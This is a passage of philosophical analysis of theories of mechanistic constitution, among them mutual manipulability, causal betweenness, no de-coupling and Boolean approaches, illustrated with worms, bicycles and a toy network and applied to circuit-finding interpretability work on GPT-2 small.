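Baumgartner and Gebharter had adopted an earlier version of Woodward's revision and found that it needed further repair. Under the revised conditions, intervening on either the folding or the potassium release can change the other, so each causes the other under Woodward's theory. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore added the requirement that X causes Y only if there is an intervention that changes X strictly before Y changes. The folding and the cell processes overlap in time, so neither causes the other, and the contradiction disappears.

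But the experiments are weaker evidence for constitution under the repaired theory. Any intervention that changes both the folding and the cells counts as a common cause of the two, which is enough to explain why they change together. The results would be the same whether the cell processes constitute the folding or the touch merely causes both. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that mutual manipulability alone is no evidence for constitution.

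Baumgartner and Gebharter propose looking for a cause of the folding that leaves all the cell processes unchanged. Further experiments should eventually reveal such a cause if the folding and the processes merely share causes, but none exists if the processes constitute the folding. A long run of failed searches is therefore indirect evidence for constitution. Their fat-handedness criterion states this formally. A set {Φ₁, …, Φₙ} satisfies it if every intervention on Ψ is a common cause of Ψ and at least one member of the set. They count the members as components if these also satisfy mutual manipulability. Because the fat-handedness criterion covers every possible intervention, experiments can give only inductive evidence that a set satisfies it.

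The words "at least one member" limit what the criterion can establish about any single part. In the toy network of seven units, the output is *k* · *d* · max(*a*, *b*). Let Ψ be the activity that produces an output of 1, which occurs when *u*, *k*, *d* and at least one of *a* and *b* are on. Nobody can start or stop Ψ without changing one of these five units, so the set {*u*, *k*, *d*, *a*, *b*} satisfies the criterion. It still does if the idle unit *c* is added, because the larger set still contains a member that changes. The set fails if *k* is left out, because switching off *k* stops Ψ and leaves the other four units unchanged.

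Fat-handedness can therefore reveal that a component is missing from a proposed circuit, but not that one is superfluous. Even missing components may go unnoticed if the experimenter varies only the input. Unit *c* changes every time the input does, so on that evidence {*c*} alone would satisfy the criterion.

Baumgartner and colleagues make the same point about superfluous parts with an amplifier that has two transistors, the first with a heat sink. Applying a voltage warms the heat sink and amplifies the signal, and removing the voltage stops both, but the heat sink does not amplify anything. A second heat sink has come loose from its transistor, and a hammer blow that smashes it along with the first transistor also changes the amplification. Both heat sinks share causes with the amplification, but neither is a component of it. Baumgartner and Casini's no de-coupling theory relies on testing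 ever larger sets of variables to expose such cases, though never conclusively.

### One change on each level

In both amplifier cases, something other than the heat sink explains the change. The first heat sink warms up only because the transistor does, and the hammer hits two parts at once. Baumgartner and colleagues designed a narrower kind of intervention to rule out both. An intervention on a part Φ is horizontally surgical with respect to Ψ if:

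- it causes a change in Φ;
- any changes it causes in Φ and Ψ happen simultaneously;
- it directly causes a change in at most one activity on each level below Ψ.

They then prove that if such an intervention changes both Φ and Ψ, then Φ is a component of Ψ. If Φ were not a component, another activity Φ′ on the same level would have to change at the same time, because every change in a whole is realised by a simultaneous change in some component on each lower level. Simultaneous changes cannot cause one another, so the intervention must have changed Φ and Φ′ directly, which contradicts the definition because they are two activities on one level.

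The proof is valid, and unlike the criterion of fat-handedness it applies to a single part. But it assumes that wholes have components on every lower level, and the experimenter must know that nothing else on the same level changed directly. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of a needle that pinches a rat's hippocampus as the rat navigates a water maze. The pinch alters the rat's mental map of its surroundings and the oxygen level in a blood vessel. Oxygen would pass the test if the needle had not affected the neurons directly, so the experimenter has to check whether it did.

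Kistler objects that few biological mechanisms allow such interventions. Most mechanisms work in series. A touch on the worm's head, for example, directly affects only the first neuron in a chain, which then affects the later ones, so the test could identify only the first neuron as a component. Most mechanisms also work in parallel, so an intervention rarely changes just one activity on each level. A harsh touch sets off several kinds of sensory neuron at once, and within a single neuron many channel proteins change shape together.

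The objection about series assumes that the experimenter must start the behaviour from the beginning. The definition does not require this, so a neuroscientist could stimulate the third neuron in the chain halfway through the worm's retreat. But it is then unclear what it means for the retreat to change simultaneously with that neuron, because Baumgartner and colleagues represent the whole retreat by a single variable with no time attached. Krickel's *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* avoids this problem by using a separate variable for each successive phase of the behaviour. A component can then cause a later phase, and the top-down experiment becomes an ordinary causal one.

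Baumgartner and colleagues also suggest that horizontally surgical interventions might define constitution and not merely provide a sufficient test for it. The objection about parallel activity is strongest against this suggestion. A definition that excluded most channel proteins because nobody can change them one at a time would exclude a great many real components. The interventions could still provide a sufficient test, though biologists could seldom use it.

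### What carries over to neural networks

These difficulties do not arise when a researcher ablates a head in GPT-2 small and measures the logit difference, because the heads are causes of the logit difference and not parts of it. The ablation also meets Woodward's original conditions. Overwriting the head's output changes that output (I1) and cuts it off from everything the earlier layers computed (I2). It affects the rest of the network only through the new output (I3). If the new output is an average or a randomly drawn value, it does not depend on what the other heads are doing (I4). A value copied from a sentence chosen to match the prompt might, but comparing each run with an unaltered run on the same prompt removes the problem.

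Ablation measured this way establishes ordinary causation. But if the logit difference is the phenomenon, every head fails CR2. Overwriting the final scores with any numbers changes no head's output, because information flows only forward in a single pass through the network. CR2 therefore can't distinguish name movers from irrelevant heads.

When a researcher tests CR2 by changing the prompt and recording the heads, the phenomenon must instead be the whole process of completing the sentence, and the experiment has the form of diagram (C). Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" changes the process and many heads together. Some of those heads may respond to the name but contribute nothing to the answer, like the first transistor's heat sink.

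One could also take the phenomenon to be the relation between prompts and answers. Baumgartner and Casini distinguish changing an input from changing the relation between inputs and outputs. A tap on the worm's head changes the input that leads to its retreat, but changing the relation would take something like rewiring its brain. The counterpart for GPT-2 small would be to retrain it to answer with the duplicated name. This requires changing some of the weights, so it too changes the whole and its parts together.

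Whichever phenomenon the researcher chooses, then, there is no way to change the whole first and see whether the parts change as a result. In a network, though, the researcher can record every unit and see exactly how far a fat-handed intervention reached. Overwriting one head is also nearly horizontally surgical, since it directly changes no other head. But it is not surgical at the next level down, because a head's output is a list of many numbers and the researcher usually replaces all of them. Kistler found the same difficulty with channel proteins.

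### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) represents wholes and parts in two separate causal models, which it uses to define when a simple algorithm accurately describes a network. The low-level model L has a variable for each unit of the network, and the high-level model H has a variable for each step of the algorithm. An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and the description ignores any variables left over. A function for each high-level variable determines its value from the state of its group.

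The alignment also translates interventions. Fixing all the units in a group counts as setting the corresponding high-level variable, and several low-level interventions can correspond to the same high-level one. The algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network if every intervention *i* that can be translated satisfies

*τ*(Solve(L*ᵢ*)) = Solve(H*_ω(i)*)

Here *ω* translates the intervention, *τ* translates the state of the network, and "Solve" stands for the values that all the variables take under the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then applying it to the algorithm.

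As an example, suppose we align the toy network with an algorithm that has an input X, two steps D and M that each copy X, and an output Y = D · M. We align X with *x*, D with *d* and Y with *y*. The table gives four options for which units to align with M.

| Units aligned with M | Value of M | Exact abstraction? |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | No. With *x* = 1, setting *a* to 0 leaves *y* at 1, but the algorithm predicts 0 |
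| *c* | *c* | No. With *x* = 1, setting *c* to 0 leaves *y* at 1, but the algorithm predicts 0 |
| *a*, *b* | max(*a*, *b*) | Yes |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | max(*a*, *b*) | Yes |

The result for *a* and *b* improves on single-unit tests. Removing either unit alone changes nothing, but the alignment works only if both are in the group. But it still works if the idle unit *c* is added, because the function for M does not depend on *c*. Excluding *c* would require a further rule that groups be as small as possible. Nor is a unit's absence from the alignment evidence that it lies outside the circuit, since the algorithm has no step for *k* but the network cannot output 1 without it.

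A component of a circuit may also be a direction in the network's activity rather than a single neuron. Geiger and colleagues describe a small model that stores two binary inputs in two units after rotating them by 20 degrees, so that each unit holds a mixture of both. To change only the stored copy of the first input, a researcher has to change both units in a coordinated way. Ordinary interventions replace a variable's value outright, so they cannot isolate that copy in the original units. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow interventions that modify what a unit computes, and show that rotating the coordinates back turns these into ordinary interventions on new variables, which correspond to directions in the activity of the two units.

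Causal abstraction does answer the charge that interventions on wholes are incoherent. M never appears in the same causal model as *a* and *b*, so there is no second path for I3 to forbid. Setting M to 0 means setting *a* and *b* to 0. But this also makes CR2 true by definition. Setting M by fixing its whole group fixes every unit in the group, so if *c* is in the group, *c* changes too, and the top-down test can't exclude it. To find out whether *c* does anything, a researcher still has to change *c* on its own and see whether *y* changes. To find out about *a*, the researcher has to switch off *b* along with *a*.

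## Membership as lying on the causal path from input to output

When an experimenter taps a worm's head and records from a neuron, the tap starts the worm's retreat rather than acting on the retreat as a whole, and the neuron fires partway through. From 2014 on, several philosophers used this observation to avoid the problem of intervening on wholes. They treated the phenomenon as a process with an input and an output, and asked which parts lie on the causal path between them.

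### From wholes to processes

Harinen illustrates the tests with a bicycle brake. Squeezing the lever moves the cable, and if the cable is stuck, squeezing the lever doesn't slow the bicycle, so the cable is a component. A loose mudguard can also stop the brake from working by blocking the brake arms, but squeezing the lever doesn't loosen the mudguard. The speedometer reading falls whenever the rider brakes, but switching the speedometer off doesn't affect the braking. The mudguard and the speedometer each fail one test, so neither is a component.

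Three variables are enough to describe these experiments: the input (squeezing the lever), the part's activity φ, and the output (slowing down). A top-down experiment sets the input and measures φ, while a bottom-up experiment sets φ and measures the output. Neither requires intervening on the braking as a whole, and each tests an ordinary causal claim about separate events. Harinen called the resulting view "causal inbetweenness". Craver had already presented the main idea in his 2007 book, where he explained that one intervenes on a behaviour by providing the conditions under which it regularly occurs. Prychitko, whom Kistler quotes, likewise argued that a part is a component if the input causes its activity and its activity causes the output.

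Craver, Glennan and Povich adopted this approach in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*. Baumgartner and Gebharter had allowed only three diagrams for a top-down experiment, (A) to (C), and the 2021 paper adds a fourth:

(D) I → input → … → φ → … → output

The behaviour of the whole is the entire chain from input to output. The intervention I acts only on the start of the chain, so it needs no second path to reach the part.

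### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues also replaced the old criterion with a new one, matched interlevel experiments. To establish that a part's activity φ is constitutively relevant, it is sufficient that:

- **Inhibition:** when an experimenter starts the input but prevents or inhibits φ, the output changes or does not occur.
- **Stimulation:** when an experimenter stimulates φ, the output occurs.
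- **Detection:** when an experimenter starts the input and the output occurs, φ occurs too.
- **Matching:** the activities in the inhibition and stimulation experiments are of the same kind as those in the detection experiment, and their values fall in overlapping ranges.

The matching clause prevents a vague word such as "activation" from covering two different activities. Suppose a neuron fires in oscillating bursts when someone touches a worm's head and the worm retreats. An experimenter then drives the neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second, and the worm turns. The neuron was "activated" both times, but the steady firing may never occur without the experimenter's stimulation, and the bursts may have no effect.

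Their second example concerns quantity. Brushing a worm's head makes the touch neuron ALML fire faster, and extreme stimulation can raise its firing rate enough to kill the neuron, but no amount of brushing does. This example is a weaker argument for a separate clause. The output is the neuron's death, which brushing never produces, so there is no process from brushing to death that the firing could be part of.

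Matching also matters in inhibition experiments. Many neurons fire at a low rate all the time. Silencing one completely takes it outside the range seen in either a touched or an untouched worm, and the retreat may then fail only because other neurons depended on its background firing. Setting an attention head's output to zero carries the same risk. Craver and colleagues concede that the clause is vague, since they have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind or when their ranges overlap.

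### Causal betweenness

The 2021 paper also proposes what the four-clause test detects: "constitutive relevance is causal betweenness". A part's activity belongs to the mechanism if it lies causally between the input and the output.

Hans Reichenbach defined causal betweenness in 1956 using probabilities. Roughly, an event B lies between A and C if

P(C | B) > P(C | A) and P(C | A ∧ B) = P(C | B)

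Under the second condition, once B has occurred, knowing about A makes no difference to how probable C is. Wesley Salmon objected that a cause can lie on the path to an effect and still make it less likely. For example, a football may go into the goal off the referee's head, although a ball that hits the referee usually goes elsewhere. Craver and colleagues therefore drop the probabilities and require a continuous process in which A contributes to producing B and B contributes to producing C. They leave open what "producing" amounts to, and acknowledge that such accounts have difficulty with inhibition.

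The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small are much like the referee's head. They lie between the prompt and the answer, but stimulating them should make "Mary" less likely, so they would fail the stimulation clause if the output is defined as the right name. They can still be components under the thesis, even though the test cannot identify them.

### Causes and effects within the whole

Krickel had proposed a related account in 2018 that keeps the whole. A mouse swimming through a water maze has spatial parts, such as its hippocampus, and its swim has temporal parts, such as a left turn. A spatial part and a temporal part can be separate events, so one can cause the other. The left turn may cause activity in the hippocampus a moment later, which may in turn help the mouse find the hidden platform. On this account, X's activity is constitutively relevant to the behaviour of S if and only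 if:

- X's activity is a spatial part of S's behaviour;
- some temporal part of S's behaviour causes X's activity;
- X's activity causes some temporal part of S's behaviour.

The hippocampus meets these conditions. The stomach is also active during the swim, but in a normal mouse the stomach and the turns don't affect each other. Krickel imagines a mouse with a weak stomach that growls when the mouse moves quickly, and the growling then disturbs its movements. The stomach would be a component for that mouse but not for mice in general. If a component acts during the first phase of the behaviour, no earlier phase can cause its activity, so Krickel divides that phase into shorter ones.

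Harinen and Krickel rely on much the same experiments but interpret them differently. Harinen concludes that the relation between a whole and a single component is causal. Krickel holds that the component is causally related to phases of the behaviour, but that its relation to the whole behaviour is non-causal. Krickel's conditions are also necessary, so they can exclude the stomach. They exclude some backup parts too, because they test for causes with everything off the route fixed at its actual value. While one kidney is working, for example, removing the other may change nothing.

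### A part can pass every test without carrying any influence

Baumgartner and Casini object that "causally between" could mean three different things, and that none of them fits the new criterion.

On the path reading, a part is between the input and the output if the input affects the part and the part affects the output. Detection establishes the first link, and either inhibition or stimulation establishes the second, so one of the three experiments is unnecessary, and so is matching. The criterion could still be correct, since a sufficient condition can include unnecessary requirements. But Craver and colleagues insist on matching, which suggests that they take membership to require more than lying on a path.

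The process reading is stronger because it requires influence to pass all the way through the part. Baumgartner and Casini illustrate the difference with the drug finasteride. Suppose finasteride lowers testosterone and very low testosterone makes hair grow, but the drug can't lower testosterone far enough. A causal path then runs from the drug to hair growth, yet taking the drug never makes hair grow.

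They then describe a system that meets all four clauses without any influence passing through the part Φ. The input always switches on a second intermediate link, Ω. What else happens depends on the background context:

| Context | When is Φ on? | When is the output on? | Experiment that succeeds here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | When Φ and Ω are both on | Inhibition |
| 2 | Never, unless an experimenter switches it on | When Φ is on | Stimulation |
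| 3 | When the input is on | When Ω is on | Detection |

In context 1, an experimenter turns on the input, the output follows, and switching off Φ stops the output. In context 2, switching on Φ produces the output. In context 3, turning on the input switches on Φ and produces the output. Φ takes the same values throughout, so matching also holds. But the input has no effect on Φ in contexts 1 and 2, and Φ has no effect on the output in context 3. On the process reading, the criterion is therefore wrong to count Φ as a component.

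The counterexample depends on running the three experiments in different contexts. If detection requires Φ to respond to the input, Φ passes only one experiment in any single context, so requiring the same context for all three would exclude it. Biologists might struggle to meet this requirement, since they often run the experiments on different animals. Neural network researchers can meet it by using the same prompt, but they usually report averages over many prompts, which can recreate the problem.

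Suppose that a third of the prompts in a test set put a network in each context, and score "on" as 1 and "off" as 0. The averages would be:

- With the input on, removing Φ lowers the output from 2/3 to 1/3.
- With the input off, switching on Φ raises the output from 0 to 1/3.
- Turning on the input raises Φ from 1/3 to 2/3.

Φ carries none of the input's effect on the output, even though it appears to pass every test. If the researcher leaves the input on but sets Φ on each prompt to the value it would have had with the input off, the output stays the same on every prompt.

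Baumgartner and Casini recommend a different check, taken from Woodward. The experimenter holds Ω at its original value, changes the input, and looks for any remaining effect on the output. In this system no effect remains in any context, so the input does not affect the output through Φ. If the experimenter holds Φ fixed instead, the input still affects the output through Ω in context 3. This check requires knowing all the paths in advance, and biologists rarely do.

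### The bottom bracket

The spindle inside a bicycle's bottom bracket is clearly a component. Pedalling turns it, stopping it stops the bicycle, and turning it directly drives the bicycle. The bracket passes only the inhibition test. Craver and colleagues still hold that the bracket lies causally between pedalling and moving, because the spindle's rotation within the bracket does, and the bracket is part of that event. They think every mechanism relies on stable structures of this kind.

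Baumgartner and Casini reply that this places the bracket between pedalling and moving only in space and time. Pedalling has no effect on the bracket, so no causal path runs from the pedals through it. In a causal model, the bracket is like the oxygen in a forest fire. A burning match starts a fire only if oxygen is present, but the match doesn't produce the oxygen:

match → fire ← oxygen

The bracket counts as a component only on the modulation reading, on which a component either lies on the path or affects what happens along it. But gravity, the temperature, the wind and the friction of the road all affect how pedalling moves a bicycle, so they would be components too. According to Baumgartner and Casini, the only general way to exclude them is to require that standing conditions be parts of the bicycle. They argue that Craver and colleagues can't require this, because their account replaces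 the whole with an input and an output to avoid the problems of the old criterion.

That argument is too quick. The old criterion was incoherent because it required interventions on the whole. Using the whole only to list the candidates requires none, so Craver and colleagues could restore the parthood condition without the incoherence. The condition would not help with processes that have no clear whole, such as the erosion of a riverbank, and it would admit a great deal even for a bicycle, since the weight of the frame also affects how the bicycle moves.

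Kistler would solve the problem by dropping the assumption that only activities can be constituents. He thinks the same kinds of experiments can then show that a stable condition is constitutively relevant. But his version of the criterion requires the input to affect the constituent, and pedalling does not affect the bracket. Including stable conditions therefore requires a separate test, which he does not supply.

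### Excluding non-components

The 2021 criterion gives only a sufficient condition, so a part that fails it may still be relevant. Baumgartner and Casini regard this as a serious loss. Craver had wanted to rule out sterile effects such as blood flow, but an explanation that cites blood flow is consistent with the new criterion, because blood flow might be a relevant part that the experiments can't detect.

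Craver and colleagues accept that the experiments miss some components, and they also recommend using other evidence. Researchers can use correlations to narrow down the possible mechanisms, check which events come first, or look at the anatomy. For instance, two neurons that share no synapse cannot signal to each other directly.

Unlike the test, the betweenness thesis also provides a way to exclude parts. If components are exactly the things that lie between input and output, we can exclude a part by showing that no influence passes through it. This takes more than one experiment that finds no effect, because influence might pass through the part in another context or when a backup is missing. The objection therefore holds for the four clauses but not for the whole theory.

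### Has constitution become a kind of causation?

Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the revision rescued the criterion by giving up constitution, the relation between a whole and its parts that the criterion was meant to capture. On this view, only causal mediation remains, in which one event affects another through a third. Şerban examines classic experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a neuron. The experiments that meet the four clauses establish mediation and do not require a further relation of constitution. Şerban also rejects several defences of constitution, including appeals to its special explanatory value and to levels. Şerban still regards mechanistic research as successful, and attributes that success to researchers' skill in investigating complicated causal structures at several scales.

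Baumgartner and Casini make the same complaint, but treat it as a reason to look for a better theory of constitution. Craver and colleagues had already accepted part of the complaint. They describe constitutive relevance as a kind of causal mediation, cite Judea Pearl's work on mediation, and call the convergence "a desired outcome". They still deny that a part causes its whole. The firing of ALML is one event in the causal chain that makes up the retreat, so it neither causes the retreat nor is caused by it.

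Both sides can be right. Being a link in a chain is not the same relation as causing something, but an experimenter who knows that ALML's firing mediates between the tap and the retreat needs no further experiment to show that it is a link. This is a problem for anyone who wanted constitution to be a separate dimension of explanation, but not for someone who only wants to know which parts to include.

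Kistler raises a different problem, about levels. If the retreat is a chain of neural activities, and each neural activity is itself a chain of molecular activities, then the retreat is one long chain of molecular activities. Repeating this step leads to a single chain at the most basic level, if there is one, and "neuron" and "retreat" would be mere tags for stretches of it. Kistler calls this mechanistic nihilism and argues against it on the grounds that biologists touch, stimulate and measure whole worms and whole neurons, not just their smallest constituents. He adds that there may be no basic level, and that the concept of causation may not apply to fundamental physics.

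Craver and colleagues maintain that their account has levels, with the input-output relation above the activities that sustain it. Aizawa, in *The Confirmation of Non-Causal Dependencies*, considers how they might answer Kistler. If the criterion gives only sufficient conditions, it need not match what scientists do, and the appeal to scientific practice is irrelevant. But the criterion would then be of little interest to philosophers of science. If it is meant to describe how scientists find components, Kistler's objection stands.

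Aizawa also doubts that scientists generally rely on such experiments. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley held a nerve fibre at a fixed voltage. The early current flowed inwards in a solution containing sodium, outwards in one without it, and inwards again when they returned the fibre to the first solution. They inferred that sodium ions were crossing the membrane, although they could not measure this directly. This limits Şerban's argument too. Experiments that meet the clauses may establish only mediation, but scientists also infer what a process consists of from experiments that do not meet them.

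In Kistler's alternative, researchers first build a separate causal model for each suspected component, using interventions and measurements suited to its level. In the worm, they touch the head with an instrument of about the right size, record from the neuron with an electrode, and watch the whole animal through a lens. They then combine the models. If the neuron lies inside the worm, acts between the touch and the retreat, and mediates between them, they may infer that its activity is a constituent. This approach keeps the levels but selects components by much the same causal evidence as the 2021 criterion, plus a location requirement.

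### Circuits as mediators

The process view suits neural networks better than it suits most biology. Wang and colleagues defined their phenomenon by an input, a prompt about two names, and an output, the logit difference. A researcher can read every possible path between the two from the network's design. In the toy network of seven units, *u*, *d*, *a* and *b* lie between the input and the output, but *c* and *e* do not. This classification is correct, whereas the experiments on single units identified only *u*. The constant unit *k* is a case like the bottom bracket.

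The architecture also rules out some components in a way that no experiment could overturn. In a transformer, the output of a last-layer attention head at any position but the final one can't affect the prediction of the next token, so it can't be part of the circuit for that prediction.

Whether a head counts as a mediator or a standing condition can depend on which change in the input the researcher studies. Suppose the researcher replaces the second "John" with "Mary" in the example sentence. The previous token heads contribute to the task at "went", the word after the first "John". Heads can't attend to later positions, so nothing at "went" changes, and these heads are a standing condition for this comparison. If the researcher changes the first "John" instead, the heads copy different information and therefore lie on the causal path. A claim about membership should therefore specify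 the range of inputs as well as the task.

A bigger difficulty is that almost everything in a transformer lies on some path from input to output. The heads all share the residual stream, so changing a name in the input slightly alters the output of most heads at that position and later ones, and most of those changes have some effect on the final scores. On the path reading, nearly the whole network would be the circuit. Requiring influence to pass all the way through a head excludes few heads, since a little passes through most of them. Mediation analysis can provide a more useful measure, how much of the input's effect passes through each head, but causal betweenness provides no cutoff below which a head stops being a component.

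## Theories that do not need ideal interventions on wholes

No one can intervene ideally on a whole with respect to its own parts, because anything that changes the whole also changes at least one of them. Some theories avoid this problem by defining components without mentioning interventions. Jens Harbecke, in *Mechanistic Constitution in Neurobiological Explanations* (2010), and Mark Couch, in 2011, defined them by asking which activities regularly occur together with the phenomenon. Both built on an analysis of causes that J. L. Mackie published in 1965.

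### Minimal sufficient conditions

Mackie's example is a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not sufficient by itself, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. It was not necessary either, because lightning could also have started a fire. But the three factors together were sufficient, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

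Couch and Harbecke apply this to parts and wholes. A set of activities is minimally sufficient for a phenomenon if it guarantees the phenomenon and would no longer do so if any member were missing. According to Harbecke (2018), in *Two challenges for a boolean approach to constitutive inference*, an activity φ constitutes a phenomenon ψ if and only if:

1. φ belongs to a minimally sufficient condition φX₁ for ψ, where X₁ stands for the other activities in the condition.
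2. φX₁ is one option in a list φX₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ … ∨ Xₙ. Every option is minimally sufficient for ψ, ψ never occurs without at least one of them, and this would be false of any shorter list.
3. When φ and X₁ occur together, they jointly occupy the same region of space and time as an occurrence of ψ.

The first two conditions are Mackie's, and the third distinguishes constitution from causation. The definition correctly counts backups as components. For example, each kidney can belong to a different minimally sufficient condition for regulating the blood plasma, so both are components even though removing one changes nothing.

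The definition does less well on the toy network, whose output is *y* = *k* · *d* · max(*a*, *b*). Without interventions, the network has only two states. When the input is 1, every unit except *e* is on and *y* = 1. When the input is 0, only *k* is on and *y* = 0. In these data *y* = 1 exactly when *c* = 1, so *c* = 1 is minimally sufficient by itself, and the definition wrongly counts the idle unit *c* as a component. It also wrongly excludes *k*, because *k* is on in both states and adds nothing to any sufficient condition.

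They change once an experimenter sets *d*, *a*, *b* and *c* independently. Across all sixteen combinations, *y* = 1 exactly when

(*d* ∧ *a*) ∨ (*d* ∧ *b*)

The minimally sufficient sets are now {*d*, *a*} and {*d*, *b*}, and *c* drops out. If the experimenter varies *k* as well, the sets become {*k*, *d*, *a*} and {*k*, *d*, *b*}.

So although the definition does not mention interventions, it gives the right answer here only for data that interventions produce. A defender could reply that the relevant regularities cover every possible run, including those that never happen. That would exclude *c*, but a run with *a* on and *c* off is possible only if something interferes with the network. The theory avoids intervening on the whole, but it still depends on changing the parts separately.

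### Parts that cause one another

Unit *u* has to be varied separately from *d*, *a*, *b* and *c* because it controls them, and it makes no difference to the output while an experimenter is setting those four by hand. Harbecke therefore varies units together only if none of them causes another. The toy network has two such sets that cannot be enlarged, {*u*, *k*, *e*} and {*d*, *a*, *b*, *c*, *k*, *e*}. Varying the first shows that *u* and *k* are jointly sufficient, and varying the second gives the sufficient sets {*k*, *d*, *a*} and {*k*, *d*, *b*}. The method therefore counts *u*, *k*, *d*, *a* and *b* as components and leaves out *c* and *e*, which is correct for all seven units.

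To use the method, a researcher must already know which parts affect which others. Harbecke acknowledges that this knowledge must come from a separate theory of causation. For a transformer, it comes from the architecture. The twelve heads in one layer of GPT-2 small cannot affect one another at the same position, so a researcher could test all 4,096 ways of switching them on and off. But heads are not simply on or off, and Harbecke's method requires two-valued variables and strict regularities.

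Harbecke illustrates the method with a 2007 experiment in which volunteers received either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo 45 minutes before a brain scan. He reports that an amygdala response associated with empathy occurred only in the oxytocin group, and infers that oxytocin activity partly constitutes that response. The example is better as an illustration than as evidence, because the title of the experimenters' paper reports that oxytocin *attenuates* amygdala responses, and Harbecke concedes that he turned statistical data into a yes-or-no result.

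The inference also requires the two groups to be alike in every other relevant respect. Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, object that no experiment of this kind can establish constitution, because an intervention that changes both the part and the whole may have affected the whole by another route. Harbecke answers that some other component must then have changed too, so the groups were not alike and the method does not support a conclusion. This is a good defence of the method's logic, but a biologist cannot check whether undiscovered components have changed. A researcher can check for such changes in a neural network by recording every unit.

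A second objection is that the method finds only causes of the output. Harbecke replies that components are often too fine-grained to count as causes of a large-scale behaviour. Molecules may be too fine-grained to count as causes of empathy, but the reply is hard to apply to the toy network, which computes *y* directly from *k*, *d*, *a* and *b*.

### Unbreakable coupling

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, no de-coupling, turns the impossibility of intervening on a whole into the definition of constitution. As Baumgartner and Casini restate it, Φ₁ is constitutively relevant to Ψ if and only if some set of variables V contains Ψ and a set **Φ** = {Φ₁, …, Φₙ} such that:

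- **Parthood:** whatever the members of **Φ** jointly do is part, in space and time, of an occurrence of Ψ.
- **Coupling:** anything in V that causes Ψ also causes some member of **Φ**, which makes it a common cause of the two.
- **Minimality:** Coupling would fail if any member were removed from **Φ**.
- **No de-coupling:** Coupling still holds however many variables researchers add to V.

Their example is a cruising car. Starting the engine starts both the cruise and the air conditioning, and a crash that stops the cruise may also bend the ashtray. The air conditioning and the ashtray therefore share causes with the cruise. But each of these causes also changes the engine or another working part, so the set of parts is still coupled to the cruise without the air conditioning and the ashtray, and Minimality removes both.

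Baumgartner and Gebharter treated a long, failed search for a cause that affects the whole while bypassing its parts as indirect evidence for constitution. Baumgartner and Casini add that this failure needs explaining. A model that contains only common causes can fit all the data collected so far, but it does not explain why nobody has found a bypassing cause. They therefore infer constitution as the best explanation. No single experiment can prove constitution, whereas one experiment can prove causation in ideal conditions.

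The definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions, so it can exclude parts as well as include them, unlike the 2021 criterion of matched experiments. The exclusions are also provisional, because a set fails if a cause of Ψ bypasses all of it, but any one member may still belong to a different set that passes.

In *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*, Şerban and Holm argue that the theory describes neuroscientists' reasoning about memory better than mutual manipulability does. Their example is long-term potentiation, a lasting change in the connections between neurons that may contribute to spatial learning.

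Baumgartner and Casini count both kidneys as components, possibly in different minimal sets. They exclude the bottom bracket of a bicycle because, they argue, it is a standing condition and shares no causes with the bicycle's movement. But a hammer blow that breaks the bracket also stops the bicycle, so the two can share a cause. They could better argue that the same blow stops the spindle from turning, so a set that contains the spindle does not need the bracket.

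That reason creates a problem for any mechanism whose parts work in series. Let Ψ again be the activity in the toy network that occurs when *u*, *k*, *d* and at least one of *a* and *b* are on. In an intact run, an experimenter can stop Ψ by switching off *u*, *k* or *d*, or by switching off *a* and *b* together. Each of these interventions must change at least one unit in a coupled set, even if the experimenter holds the other units on. The minimal sets are {*u*, *k*, *d*, *a*} and {*u*, *k*, *d*, *b*}. Together they include all five working units and exclude *c* and *e*.

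But *u* qualifies only because the description of Ψ mentions it. Suppose Ψ is just the final step, which needs *k*, *d* and one of *a* and *b*. Whenever *u* affects that step, it also changes *d*, so *u* is redundant and Minimality excludes it. The theory may exclude even the car's engine, since anything that changes the cruise seems to change how the wheels turn. In GPT-2 small, the previous token heads affect the answer only through later heads. If the phenomenon is the last step of producing "Mary", the theory would exclude the previous token heads.

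Another objection is to the term "common cause". If a part and its whole do not lie on separate causal paths, as *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* argues, nothing can be a common cause of both. Baumgartner and Casini report that Woodward raised a similar objection: it must be possible to fix the two effects of a common cause independently. They answer that the label does not matter and that readers may say "two-path cause" instead.

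One could also drop the paths and require only that whatever changes Ψ changes at least one member of **Φ**. This avoids the objection, but it amounts to requiring that Ψ supervenes on **Φ**, and components are then the members of the smallest sets on which the whole supervenes. This definition is clear, but it weakens the argument from explanation, because constitution and unbreakable coupling become nearly the same thing and one can hardly explain the other.

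### Constitution in a Bayes net

Alexander Gebharter proposed in 2017 that researchers could look for components with software designed to find causes. The software works with causal Bayes nets, diagrams in which an arrow runs from each variable to its direct effects. The diagram determines how the joint probability of all the variables breaks down:

P(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ) = P(*v*₁ | parents of *v*₁) × … × P(*v*ₙ | parents of *v*ₙ)

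A variable's "parents" are the variables with arrows into it. Gebharter argued that, in suitable circumstances, the formula still holds if some arrows run from parts to wholes. Casini and Baumgartner (2020), in *The PC Algorithm and the Inference to Constitution*, say this assumes that constitution behaves like deterministic direct causation.

The PC algorithm, which Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour published in 1991, starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are statistically independent, either outright or conditional on some of their neighbours. It then determines the direction of as many remaining links as it can. A researcher who already knows which variables describe parts of which wholes can interpret a link between a part and its whole as constitution, and a link between two parts as causation.

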